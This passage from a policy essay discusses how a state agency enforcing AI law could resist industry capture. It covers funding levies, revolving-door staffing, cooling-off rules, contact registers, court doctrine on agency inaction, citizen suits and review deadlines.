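An official can ignore even an excellent tip, and the agency's budget, hiring and private meetings affect how likely that is. When legislators set the budget each year, an industry can weaken enforcement by lobbying them for cuts. Funding the agency through industry fees avoids this, but it makes the agency dependent on the companies if they can threaten to leave for another regulator, as lenders could with the Office of Thrift Supervision. The levies in New York and Illinois are safer, because a developer can't avoid them by choosing another regulator. A legislature should fix the levy formula for several years and send the money to the agency regardless of how many cases it brings. The legislature would then have less power to rein in an agency that wasted the money or bullied companies.

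Skilled staff are harder to secure than money. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* lists 18 writers and advisers, six of whom had changed employers by the time it came out in November 2026. One went to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic, one (Ball) to OpenAI, two to the funder Coefficient Giving and one to a research institute. These moves are not evidence that anyone shaped their advice to get a job. But when governments, developers and outside critics all want the same few people, a rule that keeps experts away from industry will also keep many of them away from government.

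A *cooling-off period* bars officials from working for a regulated company for some time after they leave. The study of Australian nursing-home inspectors gives little support to a broad ban, but inspectors who hoped for an industry job were more sympathetic to the industry, so a narrow rule is reasonable. It could require an official who led a case against a developer to wait a year, on full state pay, before joining that developer. A second rule could keep officials hired from a developer off cases about it for two years. Even these rules would hurt a ten-person office. If three of the ten had recently come from the same developer, only seven could work on its case, and perhaps none of them would know its systems.

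A public register of contacts shows who has been talking to officials. The US Federal Communications Commission has a well-tested version, which in many proceedings requires anyone who argues a case to officials in private to file a summary, normally within two business days. An agency enforcing AI law could require the same for meetings about rules, settlements and decisions not to act. Routine technical calls should stay off the public register, because engineers will say less if they expect their words to be made public. The agency should still keep a private record of those calls for a court or an inspector general to review.

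### When an agency does nothing

American courts will often stop an agency that goes too far, but they rarely order one to act. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review a refusal to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its budget, its chances of winning and its other priorities, which judges are poorly placed to do. It added that an agency that does nothing is not using its coercive power against anyone.

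The presumption does not hold if the statute tells the agency when it must act. In an earlier case about union elections, the Court allowed review of the Labor Secretary's refusal to sue because the law said the Secretary "shall" investigate a complaint and sue after finding probable cause. *Heckler* also left open whether courts could intervene if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties.

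*United States v. Texas* (2023) made it harder to sue the government for weak enforcement. Texas and Louisiana argued that federal officials were arresting fewer immigrants than the law required, and both states had spent money as a result. The Court held that they lacked standing because a person or state normally has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. The states lost even though the immigration statute said officials "shall" make the arrests, so that word alone does not guarantee standing. The Court said the analysis might differ if Congress expressly let a defined group with concrete injuries sue over weak enforcement and authorised judges to order more of it.

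Neither case directly governs suits against a state attorney general in state court, but state judges are usually just as reluctant to take over a prosecutor's decisions. A legislature that wants to limit inaction should therefore give the enforcer small, definite duties that a judge can easily check, rather than ask judges to decide whether a case deserves to be brought. Such duties could include answering a complaint within 60 days, requesting the relevant logs, or publishing reasons for closing a case.

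US election law goes further. If the Federal Election Commission dismisses a complaint or doesn't act on it within 120 days, the person who complained can go to court. If the judge finds the dismissal or delay unlawful and the Commission still doesn't act within 30 days, that person may sue the alleged violator directly. But the Commission can avoid this review by citing prosecutorial discretion, because a federal appeals court held in 2018 that it couldn't review a dismissal made on that ground. An AI statute should therefore transfer the right to sue after a set time or a documented breach, regardless of whether the enforcer had good reasons for not acting.

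Suppose a group gives the state evidence on 1 March that a developer never ran a test it had promised. The enforcer must request the test records by 15 March and publish a decision by 30 April. It may close the case for lack of evidence, low priority or a completed repair, but it must say which. If it publishes nothing, a second public enforcer receives the file, and the group may bring a citizen suit. A captured official can still give a weak excuse, but it will be public, and the second enforcer can check it against the evidence.

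Deadlines can also produce bad decisions. The FDA has had to meet deadlines for reviewing drugs since 1992. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to run into serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the study's data. An agency enforcing AI law under similar pressure might close difficult cases on the last day, so it should be able to extend the deadline once if it publishes a reason.

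If an office received 400 complaints a year and each decision took 20 hours, it would need 8,000 hours a year, enough work for about five full-time staff. The deadline should therefore apply only to complaints that name a specific duty and include some evidence.

What happens after a deadline passes matters as much as the deadline. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order to halt a developer's work would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. That protects the company from a careless official, but it also lets a captured official end the halt by missing a filing. When there is a dispute over whether a safety measure is adequate, the blueprint instead stops further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. Delay then hurts the developer, so it has good reason to produce evidence quickly. But a mistaken objection could stop a safe model for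 weeks, so this rule is best kept for severe risks, with a quick hearing before a judge.

Published reasons for closing a case can reveal secrets or show other developers which violations the enforcer tends to ignore. If the state closes a case because it can't yet test for a certain kind of deception, saying so would tell developers that this deception is unlikely to be caught. The enforcer could immediately publish only the general category of reason, give the full reasons to a judge or a legislative committee, and release them once the developer has fixed any weakness they would expose. Until then, the public would have to trust a small group of insiders, whom developers will also try to influence.
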